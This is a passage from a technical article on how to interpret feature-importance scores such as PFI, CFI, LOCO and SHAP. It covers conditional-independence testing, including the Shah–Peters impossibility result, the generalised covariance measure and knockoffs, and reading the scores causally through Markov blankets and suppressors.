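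### What a non-zero score implies

CFI gives the strongest guarantee. Suppose X adds no information about Y once the other features are known. Replacing X with a draw from its distribution given those features then leaves the joint distribution of features and outcome unchanged. Every model has the same expected error before and after, so CFI is zero. A non-zero CFI therefore implies dependence given all other features, even if the model is bad. However, computing CFI requires the distribution of X given the other features, which is often hard to estimate.

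A non-zero LOCO implies the same dependence, but only if the full model and the refitted one are both optimal. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an example in which the refitted model is not. Let X1 be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X2 = X1². X2 is redundant given X1, because X1 determines it. But suppose the analyst fits only linear models. With both features the error is zero, and without X2 the best linear prediction is a constant, with an error of 4/45, or about 0.089. LOCO is non-zero because a linear model can't compute X1² from X1.

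LOCI has the same requirement but concerns unconditional dependence. In the exclusive-or example, LOCI is zero for both coins and LOCO is 0.25 for each, because the best prediction from one coin alone is always one half.

A non-zero conditional SAGE value from an optimal model implies only that X and Y are dependent given at least one subset of the other features, possibly the empty one, and doesn't identify which subset. In an example from Reyero Lobo and colleagues, two Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.6, and the outcome is a multiple of the first. LOCO for the second feature is zero. But the second feature explains 36 percent of the variance on its own, so SAGE gives it half of that, or 18 percent of the total importance. They regard this as a defect because the feature contributes nothing of its own, but it is a defect only if the goal is to measure dependence given all other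 features.

PFI is the hardest to interpret. Ewald and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample. Let X1 and Y be independent, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X2 = X1. The model is

f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2.

On real data the two inputs cancel and the model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction for a Y unrelated to the features. Its expected squared error is 1. Shuffling X1 breaks the match between the inputs, so the prediction becomes the difference of two independent variables. This difference has variance 2, which raises the error to 1 + 2 = 3. PFI for X1 is therefore 2, although X1 is independent of Y with or without conditioning on X2. CFI is zero because a draw of X1 given X2 returns the original value.

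*Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) explains that shuffling a feature makes it independent of the outcome and the other features jointly. Permutation feature importance (PFI) can therefore rise because the original feature was linked to either the outcome or the other features. This is also why PFI tends to favour correlated features.

Even when the features are independent of each other, a non-zero PFI doesn't imply that a feature and Y are dependent. In the exclusive-or example, a perfect model has no error, but shuffling X1 makes it wrong half the time. X1 therefore has a PFI of 0.5 under squared error, although it is independent of X2 and of Y. Ewald and colleagues show that a non-zero PFI does imply that X and Y are unconditionally dependent if X is independent of the other features *given Y*. Exclusive-or violates this condition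 because, given Y, each feature determines the other.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that Y is a function of the features plus independent noise, and that the model is that function. They show that PFI is then zero exactly when X and Y are independent given all other features, and so dispute the common view that PFI concerns only unconditional dependence. The worked dataset fits their result, since its PFI is twice the squared coefficient (2 × 0.281² = 0.158), and a feature's coefficient is zero exactly when that feature adds nothing to the other one. Their theorem does not cover the counterexample with X2 = X1, because they also assume that no feature is an exact function of the others.

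The theorem holds for the ideal predictor, but analysts work with fitted models. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, X2 was a near copy of X1, and neither was related to Y. A linear model with interaction terms explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the test data, but it still contained the term 0.36 x1 − 0.36 x2. Because X1 and X2 were nearly equal, the two parts almost cancelled. Shuffling either feature broke that cancellation, so PFI rated both as relevant.

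### What a zero score implies

A zero score is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the error measure. A model that minimises expected squared error predicts the mean of Y given the features. Getting the rest of the distribution right doesn't lower that error.

Suppose a drug leaves average blood pressure unchanged but makes it swing more widely. Let Y = X2 + X1 or Y = X2 − X1, depending on a coin toss, where X1 is the size of the swing, equally likely to be 1 or 3 and independent of X2. The best prediction under squared error is X2 whatever the value of X1, and its expected error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The optimal model does not use X1, so PFI, CFI and LOCO are all zero. Yet X1 and Y are dependent, since someone who knows that X1 = 1 can rule out a deviation of 3 from X2. Ewald and colleagues make the same point with a Gaussian outcome whose variance depends on a feature.

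The remedy is a loss that scores the full predicted distribution. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Only the true distribution of Y given the features minimises it on average. In the drug example, two outcomes are equally likely given both features, so the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. Without X1, four outcomes are equally likely, so the loss is ln 4 = 1.386. LOCO for X1 is now the difference, 0.693, instead of zero.

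Raskutti and colleagues prove in general that if the loss has this property and the class of models is rich enough to contain the true distribution, LOCO is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given the other features. Under squared error, a zero means only that X doesn't change the *mean* of Y. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is equivalent to conditional independence, because the mean is the probability of "yes" and determines the whole distribution. The two are also equivalent if the features can affect only the mean, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume.

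Covert and colleagues showed that with cross-entropy loss and an optimal model, each term in the conditional SAGE average is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much X reduces the uncertainty about Y given the features in S. These terms are never negative, so they can't cancel, and a SAGE value of zero implies that X and Y are independent given *every* subset of the other features.

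The table collects the conditions that Ewald and colleagues proved. "Optimal" without further detail means optimal under either squared error or cross-entropy.

| Score for feature X | Concerns dependence between X and Y | Non-zero implies dependence if | Zero implies independence if |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | unconditionally | X is independent of the other features given Y | the model is optimal under cross-entropy, and X is independent of the other features both given Y and without it |
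| LOCI | unconditionally | the models are optimal | the models are optimal under cross-entropy |
| CFI | given all other features | always | the model is optimal under cross-entropy |
| LOCO | given all other features | the models are optimal | the models are optimal under cross-entropy |
| Drop in error from adding X to G | given the set G | the models are optimal | the models are optimal under cross-entropy |
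| Conditional SAGE | given at least one subset (non-zero) or every subset (zero) | the model is optimal | the model is optimal under cross-entropy |

Ewald and colleagues apply these rules to the bike rentals and conclude from the LOCO scores that weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday each depend on the number of rentals given all the other features. The PFI ranking doesn't support this conclusion. Even the LOCO conclusion assumes that a random forest with default settings is close to optimal, which nobody can verify from the scores.

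The table also covers only whether a score is zero, and sizes can mislead. The same simulation shows how. X4 was a near copy of X3 (X3 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1), and the outcome was

Y = X4 + X5 + X4 X5 + noise.

By Ewald and colleagues' own equation, both X4 and X5 depend on Y given all the other features. X4 does because the part of it that X3 lacks also enters Y. The paper counts only X5, and reports that LOCO and CFI identified only X5. Under squared error, X4's LOCO score works out to about 0.02, against about 2 for X5. On a chart that scales every bar to the largest, X4 is practically invisible, although Y is computed directly from it. A near copy of a feature can remove almost all of its LOCO score, so a small bar is weak evidence of independence.

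### SHAP values and conditional-independence tests

SHAP divides up a prediction rather than an error, so its calculation doesn't use the true outcome. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless shows a link between SHAP and conditional-independence tests, but the link is easy to misread.

The test takes a model that outputs a probability, an input x, a feature j and a subset C of the other features. It compares the model's output under two sampling procedures. The first fixes the features in C at their values in x and draws the remaining features from their distribution given those values. The second does the same but also fixes feature j at its value in x. The null hypothesis is that the model's output has the same distribution in both cases.

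In the simplest version of the test, one draws a single output with j fixed and K outputs without fixing it. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of the K outputs at least as large as the first) / (K + 1).

Let γ be the average output with j fixed minus the average output without fixing it. This is v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C), one of the terms that conditional SHAP averages. Teneggi and colleagues proved that for large K the expected p-value is at most 1 − γ and, if γ is negative, at least γ². At a 5 percent significance level, we can expect to reject the null hypothesis if γ is above 0.95 and shouldn't expect to reject it if γ is below −0.22, while values in between are uninformative.

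A similar bound holds for the whole Shapley value φ, where the null hypothesis is that feature j makes no difference for any subset C. The expected p-value is at most 2(1 − φ), so φ has to reach 0.975 before one can expect a rejection at the 5 percent level. Ordinary SHAP values are far lower. Teneggi and colleagues imagine a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. Even for weight, which has the largest value, the bound is 1.3, which is uninformative because a p-value can't exceed 1.

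More importantly, the null hypothesis is about the model's response at one input and doesn't involve Y. Suppose the model is f(x) = x1, where x1 is a fair coin flip independent of Y. At x1 = 1, the output is always 1 when x1 is fixed and 0 half the time when it isn't, so the null hypothesis is false. If the test compares averages of ten outputs instead of single outputs, which the method allows, the p-value is about 0.001 for large K, and it would be the same if the outcomes were replaced with random numbers. The test correctly detects that the model uses x1, even though x1 is independent of Y.

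Teneggi and colleagues contrast their test with the conditional randomization test that inspired it. The null hypothesis of that earlier test is that Y itself is independent of X given the other features.

### Which scores to use

A SHAP summary plot has the same problem. It shows SHAP values across a dataset and typically ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value. In the counterexample f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2, marginal SHAP gives the features scores of x1 and −x2. The average absolute score is 0.80 for each, so the plot shows the features as equally important, although neither is related to Y.

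A feature with a score of zero isn't safe to dismiss either. For ring-shaped data, *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a function that depends on a feature whose marginal SHAP score is zero at every point of the ring. It does this by choosing the function's outputs at points off the ring, which marginal SHAP uses as artificial inputs.

If the model is optimal under squared error, a non-zero conditional SHAP score implies that X and Y are dependent given at least one subset C of the other features, as with SAGE. This is because each term in the score is then the difference between the mean of Y given C and X and the mean of Y given C alone. But a summary plot doesn't show whether the model is close to optimal, or which subset the dependence holds for. It can suggest which features to examine next, and examining them requires the outcome data.

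CFI and LOCO are the usable scores for dependence given all other features. CFI is preferable if the distribution of the features is easier to model than the outcome, and LOCO if refitting takes little compute and the models are good. Both should be computed on data that the model didn't see in training, since a model that has memorised its training data can make pure noise look important. For dependence given a chosen set of features, the most direct score is the drop in error from adding the feature to that set. LOCI covers unconditional dependence, though an ordinary test of association between two variables is usually simpler.

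None of these statements is causal yet, as *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for computing such scores, also warns. The scores provide a claim such as "X1 and Y are dependent given X2". Ewald and colleagues point out that one can also test such a claim without computing an importance score.

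## Test that statement on finite data

With unlimited data and the best possible models, a feature that adds nothing has a LOCO score of exactly zero. In a real sample, the score is almost never exactly zero, because chance can make a useless feature look slightly helpful. To claim that X and Y are dependent given the other features, an analyst needs a test, which is a rule for deciding when a score is too large to be due to chance. A test's level is an upper bound on how often it reports dependence when there is none, usually 5 percent, and its power is how often it reports a dependence that exists.

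The null hypothesis is that X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, where Z stands for the features to condition on. In the worked dataset, X could be X1 and Z could be X2.

### Shuffling works only without Z

If there is no Z, a permutation test, described by Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2026) in *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*, solves the problem. The test computes a statistic, such as the size of the correlation between X and Y, then repeatedly shuffles the X values among the observations and recomputes it. If X and Y are independent, every ordering of the X values is equally likely, so the original data count as one of the shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles, including the original data, whose statistic is at least as large as the original one. Rejecting independence when the p-value is at most 0.05 gives a level of 5 percent for every distribution,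 sample size and choice of statistic.

This procedure fails when the test has to condition on Z. As with PFI, shuffling X also breaks its link with Z, so the test would indicate dependence even when X and Y are related only because Z influences both. X would have to be shuffled only among observations with the same Z, but if Z is continuous, no two observations have the same value.

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no method avoids this. At a fixed sample size, a test with level α must report dependence with probability at most α for *every* distribution of (X, Y, Z) that has a density and makes X and Y conditionally independent given Z. Any test that meets this requirement also reports dependence with probability at most α for every distribution with a density in which X and Y are conditionally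 dependent given Z.

At a level of 5 percent, an analyst could do equally well by ignoring the data and rejecting conditional independence at random 5 percent of the time. This theorem holds for every dependent distribution, however strong the dependence, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about attributions was a worst-case result.

The impossibility result still holds when all the variables are known to lie in a bounded range. It also holds for a yes-or-no outcome, because only Z has to be continuous. A corollary extends the result to tests with uniform asymptotic level α, meaning that the worst false-positive rate over all conditionally independent distributions falls to α or below as the sample grows. The power of such a test against each dependent distribution is still at most α in the limit.

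### Hiding X in the digits of Z

The proof shows how to turn any dependent distribution into a conditionally independent one that produces almost the same data. Suppose a test detects the dependence between X1 and Y given X2 in the worked dataset 90 percent of the time. We then alter each observation by rounding X1 to three decimals, cutting X2 off after ten decimals, and appending the digits of the rounded X1 to X2, with one extra digit for its sign. For example, X1 = 0.731 and X2 = 1.2184063917 give a new X2 of 1.218406391700731.

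The new X2 differs from the old one by less than one part in a billion, so an ordinary test will hardly ever change its verdict. But anyone who knows the new X2 exactly can read the rounded X1 from its last digits. Y then has nothing to add about X1, so the two are conditionally independent given X2. The test still reports dependence about 90 percent of the time, and now it is wrong. (A little noise in the remaining digits gives the new distribution a density, as the theorem requires.)

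A test could examine the digits from the eleventh decimal onwards, but one could hide X1 after the twentieth. Shah and Peters make this rigorous by considering many hiding places that barely overlap, and showing that at least one of them works against any given rejection rule.

This difficulty differs from the familiar one of detecting weak effects. Shah and Peters also show that some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by about 1/24 or more in the probability of some event. The two distributions in the proof can differ greatly by this measure, even though each number in one sample is almost equal to the corresponding number in the other.

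*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Let Z be Gaussian, and let X and Y each be the thirtieth decimal digit of Z plus separate Gaussian noise with variance 1. X and Y then have a correlation of 0.89, but they are independent given Z. A standard computer number holds about 16 significant digits, so the data file would not contain the digit that causes the correlation.

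Nobody expects such cases in nature, but the theorem implies that no amount of data will exclude them, so an analyst has to exclude them by assumption.

### A thresholded importance score is a test

Shah and Peters proved their theorem for conditional-independence tests. Extending it to importance scores takes a short argument, which is not a published theorem.

Suppose an analyst fits a random forest, computes LOCO for X1, and reports "X1 and Y are dependent given X2" whenever the score exceeds 0.03. This procedure takes a dataset and returns yes or no, so it is a test. The theorem applies to tests that use any computation, including random data splits and random starting weights. It also covers rules that report dependence if a bootstrap interval excludes zero, if a feature ranks among the top five, or if its average absolute SHAP value is large. If such a rule has a false-positive rate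 of at most 5 percent for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, it detects real dependence at most 5 percent of the time.

In the altered dataset, the best possible predictor could decode X1 from the digits of X2, so the true LOCO score of X1 is zero. But no analyst would fit that predictor, and any ordinary model would not use the digits and would give X1 a score near 0.061, as in the original data. With a large sample, the rule would then wrongly indicate dependence almost every time.

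The score of 0.061 is still correct as a description. Dropping X1 and refitting *this kind of model* raises the error by 0.061 on average, and ordinary error bars apply to that average. The theorem restricts the next step, which is to infer from this increase that X and Y are conditionally dependent and to claim that the method is wrong at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't restrict LOCI, which involves no conditioning, and a permutation test can accompany that score.

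Small scores are no safer to interpret than large ones. If a test has a guaranteed level of 5 percent and therefore a power of at most 5 percent, it fails to reject independence at least 95 percent of the time whether or not the dependence exists, so a failure to reject is not evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

### A weaker guarantee doesn't rescue the test

One could object that the theorem sets too high a standard, since the t-test, which checks whether an average differs from zero, fails a similar one. At any sample size, some distributions with finite variance and a zero average push its false-positive rate above 5 percent. The t-test has a weaker guarantee, called pointwise asymptotic level: for each such distribution, the false-positive rate eventually settles at or below 5 percent as the sample grows, but there is no limit on how large a sample this can take. In return, the t-test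 detects any non-zero average given enough data.

It was an open question whether any test of conditional independence could have pointwise asymptotic level α and eventually detect every dependence. Published claims from 2011 and 2012 that such tests exist rested on faulty proofs. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, shows that none exists. For any sequence of tests with pointwise asymptotic level α, and any margin however small, there is a dependent distribution for which the power in the limit is at most α plus that margin. This holds even if the dependent distributions have smooth densities.

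Her proof combines many null distributions into one. She starts with conditionally independent distributions that are hard to distinguish from a dependent one at larger and larger sample sizes, and places diluted copies of them side by side. The mixture is still conditionally independent, so the test must eventually stop rejecting it. But the test can hardly distinguish the mixture from a distribution in which one of the copies is dependent, so it must often miss that dependence too. The paper is a preprint from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it, but it contains two alternative proofs of the main result, one of which uses the theorem of Shah and Peters.

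The same preprint has a positive result. Let Δ be a measure of conditional dependence between 0 and 1 that is zero only under conditional independence. Sutherland constructs such a measure, along with an estimate that converges to it for every distribution. For a chosen threshold δ, her test rejects, in the limit, with probability

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ).

With α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.02, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. The test has some power against every dependence, which Shah and Peters's theorem rules out for tests with a uniform guarantee. But even with unlimited data, it detects this dependence only 24 percent of the time. Lowering δ as the sample grows would eventually make every dependence detectable, but for some conditionally independent distribution the false-positive rate would then keep returning to nearly 100 percent.

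An appendix applies the impossibility result to feature selection, a main use of importance scores. An analyst keeps the top-ranked features and discards the rest, assuming that this loses no information about Y. That assumption holds exactly when the discarded features are conditionally independent of Y given the ones kept. In the worked dataset, "X2 is enough" means that X1 and Y are independent given X2. Sutherland concludes that no test can both hold its false-alarm rate to α in the limit for every lossless subset and eventually detect every subset that loses information. This result applies to choosing among continuous features. Some other transformations, such as converting centimetres to inches, are lossless whatever the data and need no test.

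### Testing through regression

Shah and Peters follow their theorem with a test, the generalised covariance measure, whose assumption is at least familiar. The test is to predict X and Y separately from Z and check whether the prediction errors are correlated.

1. Fit a regression that predicts X from Z and another that predicts Y from Z.
2. For each observation i, multiply the two prediction errors to get a product Rᵢ.
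3. Compute T = √n × (mean of the Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of the Rᵢ).
4. At the 5 percent level, report dependence if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In the worked dataset, the product has a mean of 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.216 and a standard deviation of 0.569. With 100 observations and accurate regressions, T is around 10 × 0.216/0.569 = 3.8, so the test detects the dependence about 97 percent of the time.

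The test is valid if the two regressions are accurate enough and the noise meets some mild conditions. A regression's error is the average squared distance between its predictions and the true conditional mean, and the *product* of the two errors must shrink faster than 1/n. This holds if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n, and many methods exceed that rate in simple problems. The condition is on the product because inaccurate predictions from one regression do little harm unless the other regression's predictions are off in a similar way at the same values of Z.

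Suppose both regressions miss the truth by the same 0.1 at every value of Z, and the noise has variance 1. Each regression then has a mean squared error of 0.01, and under the null hypothesis the average product of the residuals is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 instead of zero. With 100 observations, this shifts T by only 0.1, which is harmless. With 40,000, it shifts T by 2, and the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis about half the time. More data make the test worse unless the regressions also improve.

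The condition is harder to meet when Z contains many features. A formula from Shah and Peters implies that at least one of the two regression functions must have roughly half as many derivatives as Z has features, unless it has a simpler structure, such as being linear in a few features. The bike-rental data has 12 features, so testing one given the other 11 would require one of the regression functions to have more than five derivatives.

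An analyst also cannot confirm the condition by measuring prediction error on new data, because that error includes noise, which the analyst cannot distinguish from a pattern the model missed. Shah and Peters demonstrate the problem with X and Y that each equal exp(−Z²/2) × sin(aZ) plus independent noise. A larger a makes the curve oscillate faster. At each of three sample sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations), they found a value of a for which their own test, using boosted decision trees as the regression, rejected the true null hypothesis too often.

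The generalised covariance measure also misses some dependence, because it detects only dependence that leaves a non-zero covariance on average over Z. In the exclusive-or example, the covariance between X1 and Y is 0.25 when X2 = 0 and −0.25 when X2 = 1. These average to zero, so the test detects nothing, although X1 has a LOCO score of 0.25. The test also misses the effect of the drug that changes only the spread of blood pressure.

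Testing the two sets of prediction errors for any dependence, instead of just covariance, can push the false-positive rate above the test's chosen level. Suppose X and Y are each Z multiplied by their own independent noise with mean zero. Then X and Y are independent given Z, and the best prediction of each from Z is zero. But both prediction errors tend to be large when Z is far from zero, so the errors are dependent. In simulations by Shah and Peters with 50 to 400 observations, a test of this kind rejected the true null hypothesis too often.

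### What goes wrong in practice

He and colleagues doubt that hidden digits explain why conditional-independence tests fail so often on real problems. They studied a popular family of tests that use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. The simplest version takes every pair of observations, multiplies their products Rᵢ and Rⱼ together, and weights the result by the similarity of their Z values. The statistic is large if observations with similar Z have products of the same sign. If every pair gets the same weight, the test is nearly the generalised covariance measure.

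With the true conditional means, a kernel test could provably have a guaranteed level at every sample size and, with suitable kernels, detect any dependence with enough data. The difficulty for these tests therefore comes entirely from estimating those means.

In one experiment, Z had three features, the regressions were fitted on 200 observations, and the test was run on another 200. When X, Y and the correlation between their noise terms all depended on the same feature of Z, the false-positive rate was 21 percent instead of 5 percent. When each depended on a different feature, it was 10 percent. With a shared feature, the two regressions make errors at the same values of Z, and the test counts this agreement as dependence. The rates come from 100 runs, so each is uncertain by about 3 or 4 percentage points, but 21 percent is still clearly far too high.

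The test's power depends on the kernel used for Z. In another experiment, the correlation between the noise in X and the noise in Y was sin(βZ), which alternates in sign. A wide kernel averages positive and negative correlations together, so they cancel, while a very narrow one leaves too few comparable observations. For β = 3, the formula of He and colleagues gives a signal about five times weaker at a kernel width of 1 than at 0.32, and about 360 times weaker at 3.2. Earlier work often reused the kernel from the regressions, but the best width for those depends on how X and Y vary with Z, not on how the correlation between their noise varies.

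One can instead choose the width that maximizes the signal-to-noise ratio on the training data. He et al. found that this greatly increased the test's power. But it can also select the width at which regression errors look most like dependence. With 200 training observations, the false-positive rate rose sharply at some widths, but with 1,000 it stayed under control at all of them.

The experiment on photographs is the closest to an attribution. It tested whether one region of a face, such as the eyes, carries information about a person's average age beyond the rest of the picture. With a network pretrained on a large collection of images, the p-values stayed above 5 percent when a region was masked. On the same photographs, the same network trained from scratch predicted less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region. The worse model made the regions look more important, so a significant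 result can result from poor training.

### Other assumptions that permit a test

If Z is discrete, the analyst can run a permutation test within each group of observations that share the same Z and combine the results. Sutherland proves that such a test can have a guaranteed level at every sample size and still detect any dependence given enough data. However, the test needs repeated values of Z, and twenty yes-or-no features already define about a million groups. Every number in a computer is technically discrete, but if Z has a million equally likely values, it takes about 1,200 observations to have an even chance of a single repeat.

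Sorting a continuous Z into bins creates repeated values but changes the hypothesis being tested. If Z is age in ten-year bins, two quantities that both rise with age remain associated within each bin, even if they are independent given exact age. Assuming smoothness largely avoids this problem. If the joint distribution of X and Y changes slowly with Z, it is nearly constant within a narrow bin, and shuffling there is nearly valid. Hidden digits violate smoothness because a tiny change in Z changes X completely. The analyst has to know roughly how slowly the distribution changes, which the data alone can't establish.

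Hore and colleagues replace the smoothness assumption with the assumption that larger values of Z never make large values of X less likely. Suppose X is blood glucose, Y is obesity and Z is age. The analyst chooses pairs of people using only Y and Z, such as a younger person who is obese and an older one who isn't. If obesity is unrelated to blood glucose given age, the older person should have the higher blood glucose at least half the time. The test randomly swaps the X values within pairs and counts how often the swapped data give a result at least as extreme as the real data. If the younger person has the higher value in all of ten pairs, a test that counts such pairs has a p-value of 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001.

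This test has a guaranteed level at every sample size and no tuning parameters. Hore and colleagues use it on diabetes data from the Pima community in Arizona to ask which of six variables are risk factors after controlling for age. But a rejection could also mean that the assumed direction is wrong. Suitable pairs of observations also become rare when Z has many features. If ten independent features must all differ in the same direction, only one pair in 512 qualifies.

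The last assumption is that the analyst knows the distribution of X given Z. In a randomised trial this holds by design. A conditional randomisation test then draws, say, 99 copies of X from that distribution without using Y. If X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, the real X is statistically indistinguishable from the copies, so the test statistic computed from it has a 1 percent chance of being the largest of the 100. That chance is the same for any relationship between Y and Z.

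The statistic can be an importance score, even the average absolute SHAP value, as long as the analyst refits the model for every copy. A poor model then reduces the test's power but doesn't cause false positives. Watson and Wright say the test's inventors advised against using it on large datasets because of the computing time.

### Importance scores that rely on these assumptions

Knockoffs apply the same idea to all features at once. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, made without looking at Y, so that swapping any set of features with their copies doesn't change the joint distribution of features and copies. A feature that adds no information about Y is then as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The original knockoff method uses this symmetry to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the features it selects.

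Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact is an importance score based on knockoffs. It is the average rise in a model's error on unseen data when a knockoff replaces the real feature. They use an ordinary t-test to check whether the rise is larger than expected by chance. The score is a form of CFI with a significance test, and it doesn't require refitting the model.

In their simulations with ten correlated features and 1,000 observations, this score kept its false-positive rate at 5 percent with linear regression, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. LOCO exceeded 5 percent with neural networks on nonlinear data. Another score based on analysis of variance had false-positive rates of up to 100 percent with random forests. However, the simulations satisfied the assumption by construction, because both the features and the method that generated the knockoffs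 were Gaussian.

The generalised covariance measure also kept its false-positive rate within the nominal level in these simulations, but it had almost no power in the nonlinear case because the outcome depended on whether each feature was in the middle half of its range. Reversing the sign of every feature therefore leaves the outcome unchanged, so positive and negative covariances cancel exactly.

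On real data, the results depend much more on the knockoff assumption. Watson and Wright applied their score to 94 breast cancer samples with 13,064 genes and found 660 of 2,609 gene sets significant. Many of the top results came from earlier cancer research, which is encouraging. But the error guarantee depends on a Gaussian approximation to the joint distribution of the 13,064 genes, and 94 samples are far too few to check it. Watson and Wright acknowledge that Shah and Peters's theorem limits their method, and cite a related result that no efficient procedure generates useful knockoffs for arbitrary distributions.

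CFI generally needs the same knowledge of the features, while LOCO needs two near-optimal models. LOCO's requirement is an assumption about prediction, like that of the generalised covariance measure. In either case, the claim should include the assumption, as in "X1 and Y are dependent given X2 at the 5 percent level, provided that the regressions on X2 are accurate."

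## Place the feature in a causal graph

Suppose an analyst knows, without error, which features are statistically dependent on Y on their own and which are dependent on Y given all the other features. These facts limit where each feature can be in the causal graph, but they don't identify which features cause Y.

### The Markov blanket

If faithfulness holds and the data include every common cause of the recorded variables, the features that depend on Y given all the others are the direct causes of Y, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. These features form the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about Y. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, restate this result and credit it to Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003).

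The result follows from d-separation. If no arrow joins X and Y, every path between them runs through other features, and the analyst conditions on all of them. Such a path is open only if every feature between X and Y is a collider. Two neighbours on a path can't both be colliders, because the arrow between them points into only one of them. The only open paths therefore have the form X → C ← Y, where C is an effect of both X and Y.

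LOCO and CFI detect dependence given all other features, so with good enough models, a non-zero score means that a feature is in the target's Markov blanket. The score doesn't show whether the feature is a cause of the target, an effect of it, or another cause of one of its effects. In the breakfast example, the blanket of diabetes contains the glucose reading, which is an effect of the disease, and carbohydrate intake, which is only another cause of the reading. In the worked dataset, X1 and X2 are both in the blanket of Y, and X2's higher score doesn't show that it is a cause.

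If a common cause is missing from the data, a feature has more possible roles. In Harel and colleagues' example with unrecorded smoking, earaches help predict cancer given gum, although they don't cause cancer, result from it, or cause any of its effects.

### A cause with no importance

Suppose salt intake X raises blood pressure M, which causes heart damage Y, and salt affects the heart in no other way. Let M = X + noise and Y = M + noise, where X and both noise terms have variance 1. If everyone's salt intake rose by 1, heart damage would rise by 1 on average.

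The best prediction of Y is M. Salt therefore has a coefficient of zero, a marginal SHAP score of zero for every patient, and a LOCO score of zero. An analyst who discards features with zero scores would discard salt, the one variable patients can change by eating differently.

If the dataset didn't include blood pressure, dropping salt would raise the squared error from 2 to 3, so its LOCO score would be 1. Recording one more variable can thus reduce a cause's score to zero without changing its effect. A zero score means at most that X has no *direct* effect relative to the chosen features.

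### Suppressors

The opposite mistake is to credit a feature that is unrelated to Y. Let Y be the activity of a brain region and H the interference from eye movements, where Y and H are independent standard normal variables. One electrode records X1 = Y + H + noise, with noise variance 0.1, and another near the eye records X2 = H.

Subtracting X2 from X1 removes the interference, so the best predictor is

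f = 0.909 (X1 − X2),

with a squared error of 0.091. Without X2, the best predictor is 0.476 X1, and its error is 0.524. Dropping X2 therefore raises the error by 0.433, although X2 is independent of Y. Both coefficients also have the same size. X2 is a suppressor, a feature that improves the prediction only by removing noise from another feature. In the graph Y → X1 ← X2, it belongs to the Markov blanket as the other cause of X1.

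Haufe and colleagues raised this problem for brain imaging in 2014. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) reports their finding that a linear model may give a large weight to a feature that doesn't pick up the signal and a small weight to one that does. Haufe and colleagues also proposed a correction, which for Gaussian data amounts to regressing each feature on the target separately. In the electrode example, this gives X1 a coefficient of 1 and X2 a coefficient of 0.

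According to Martin and Haufe, later work found that many popular attribution methods are susceptible to suppressors, and several researchers now demand that only features associated with the target get a non-zero score. But this requirement would give both coins in the exclusive-or example a score of zero, even though together they determine Y.

Martin and Haufe agree that scoring features one at a time isn't enough, but their example doesn't show this. They define Y as the product of two fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and state that neither flip matters by itself. However, learning that one flip is 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from one quarter to one half. Their claim would hold if Y were the exclusive-or of the flips, because knowing one flip would then leave the probability that Y = 1 at one half. Their remedy, cc-Shapley, uses the causal graph in the calculation.

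The suppressor X2 improves the prediction, so a high score for it isn't a computing error. But it is a mistake to conclude from the score that eye movements affect the brain region or respond to it.

### What a comparison of two models can add

Weichwald and colleagues show that analysts can learn more by checking each feature both on its own and together with the others. They distinguish *encoding* models, which predict each brain feature from the experimental condition, from *decoding* models, which predict the condition from all the features at once. A feature is relevant for encoding if, considered alone, it depends on the condition, and relevant for decoding if it depends on the condition given the other features. The importance score LOCI measures relevance for encoding, and LOCO measures relevance for decoding.

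The conclusions also depend on timing. If the condition is a stimulus that the experimenter randomises, such as a sound, brain activity can't have caused it. If the condition is a response that follows the recording, such as a hand movement, it can't have caused the recorded brain activity. The table gives the resulting rules, which assume faithfulness but allow hidden common causes.

| Depends on the target by itself | Depends on the target given the other features | Target comes first and is randomised | Target comes last |
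|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | effect of the target | possibly a cause, possibly only linked to the target by a hidden common cause |
| yes | no | indirect effect | not a direct cause |
| no | yes | not an effect, but provides context | not a cause, but provides context |
| no | no | not an effect, provides no context | not a cause, provides no context |

Most attributions come from decoding models alone. Weichwald and colleagues classify every causal conclusion from such a model as inconclusive, whether the feature is relevant or irrelevant and whether the target comes before or after the features in the causal order. Also testing whether the feature depends on the target by itself rules out some positions in the graph. Salt and heart damage are dependent, but they become independent given blood pressure, so salt isn't a direct cause. The electrode near the eye depends on Y only when X1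 is given, so it merely provides context.

Context can be informative too. Weichwald and colleagues cite a study that found this pattern for gamma oscillations, which are fast brain waves. Assuming that no relevant cause was missing, the study concluded that gamma oscillations influence the sensorimotor rhythm.

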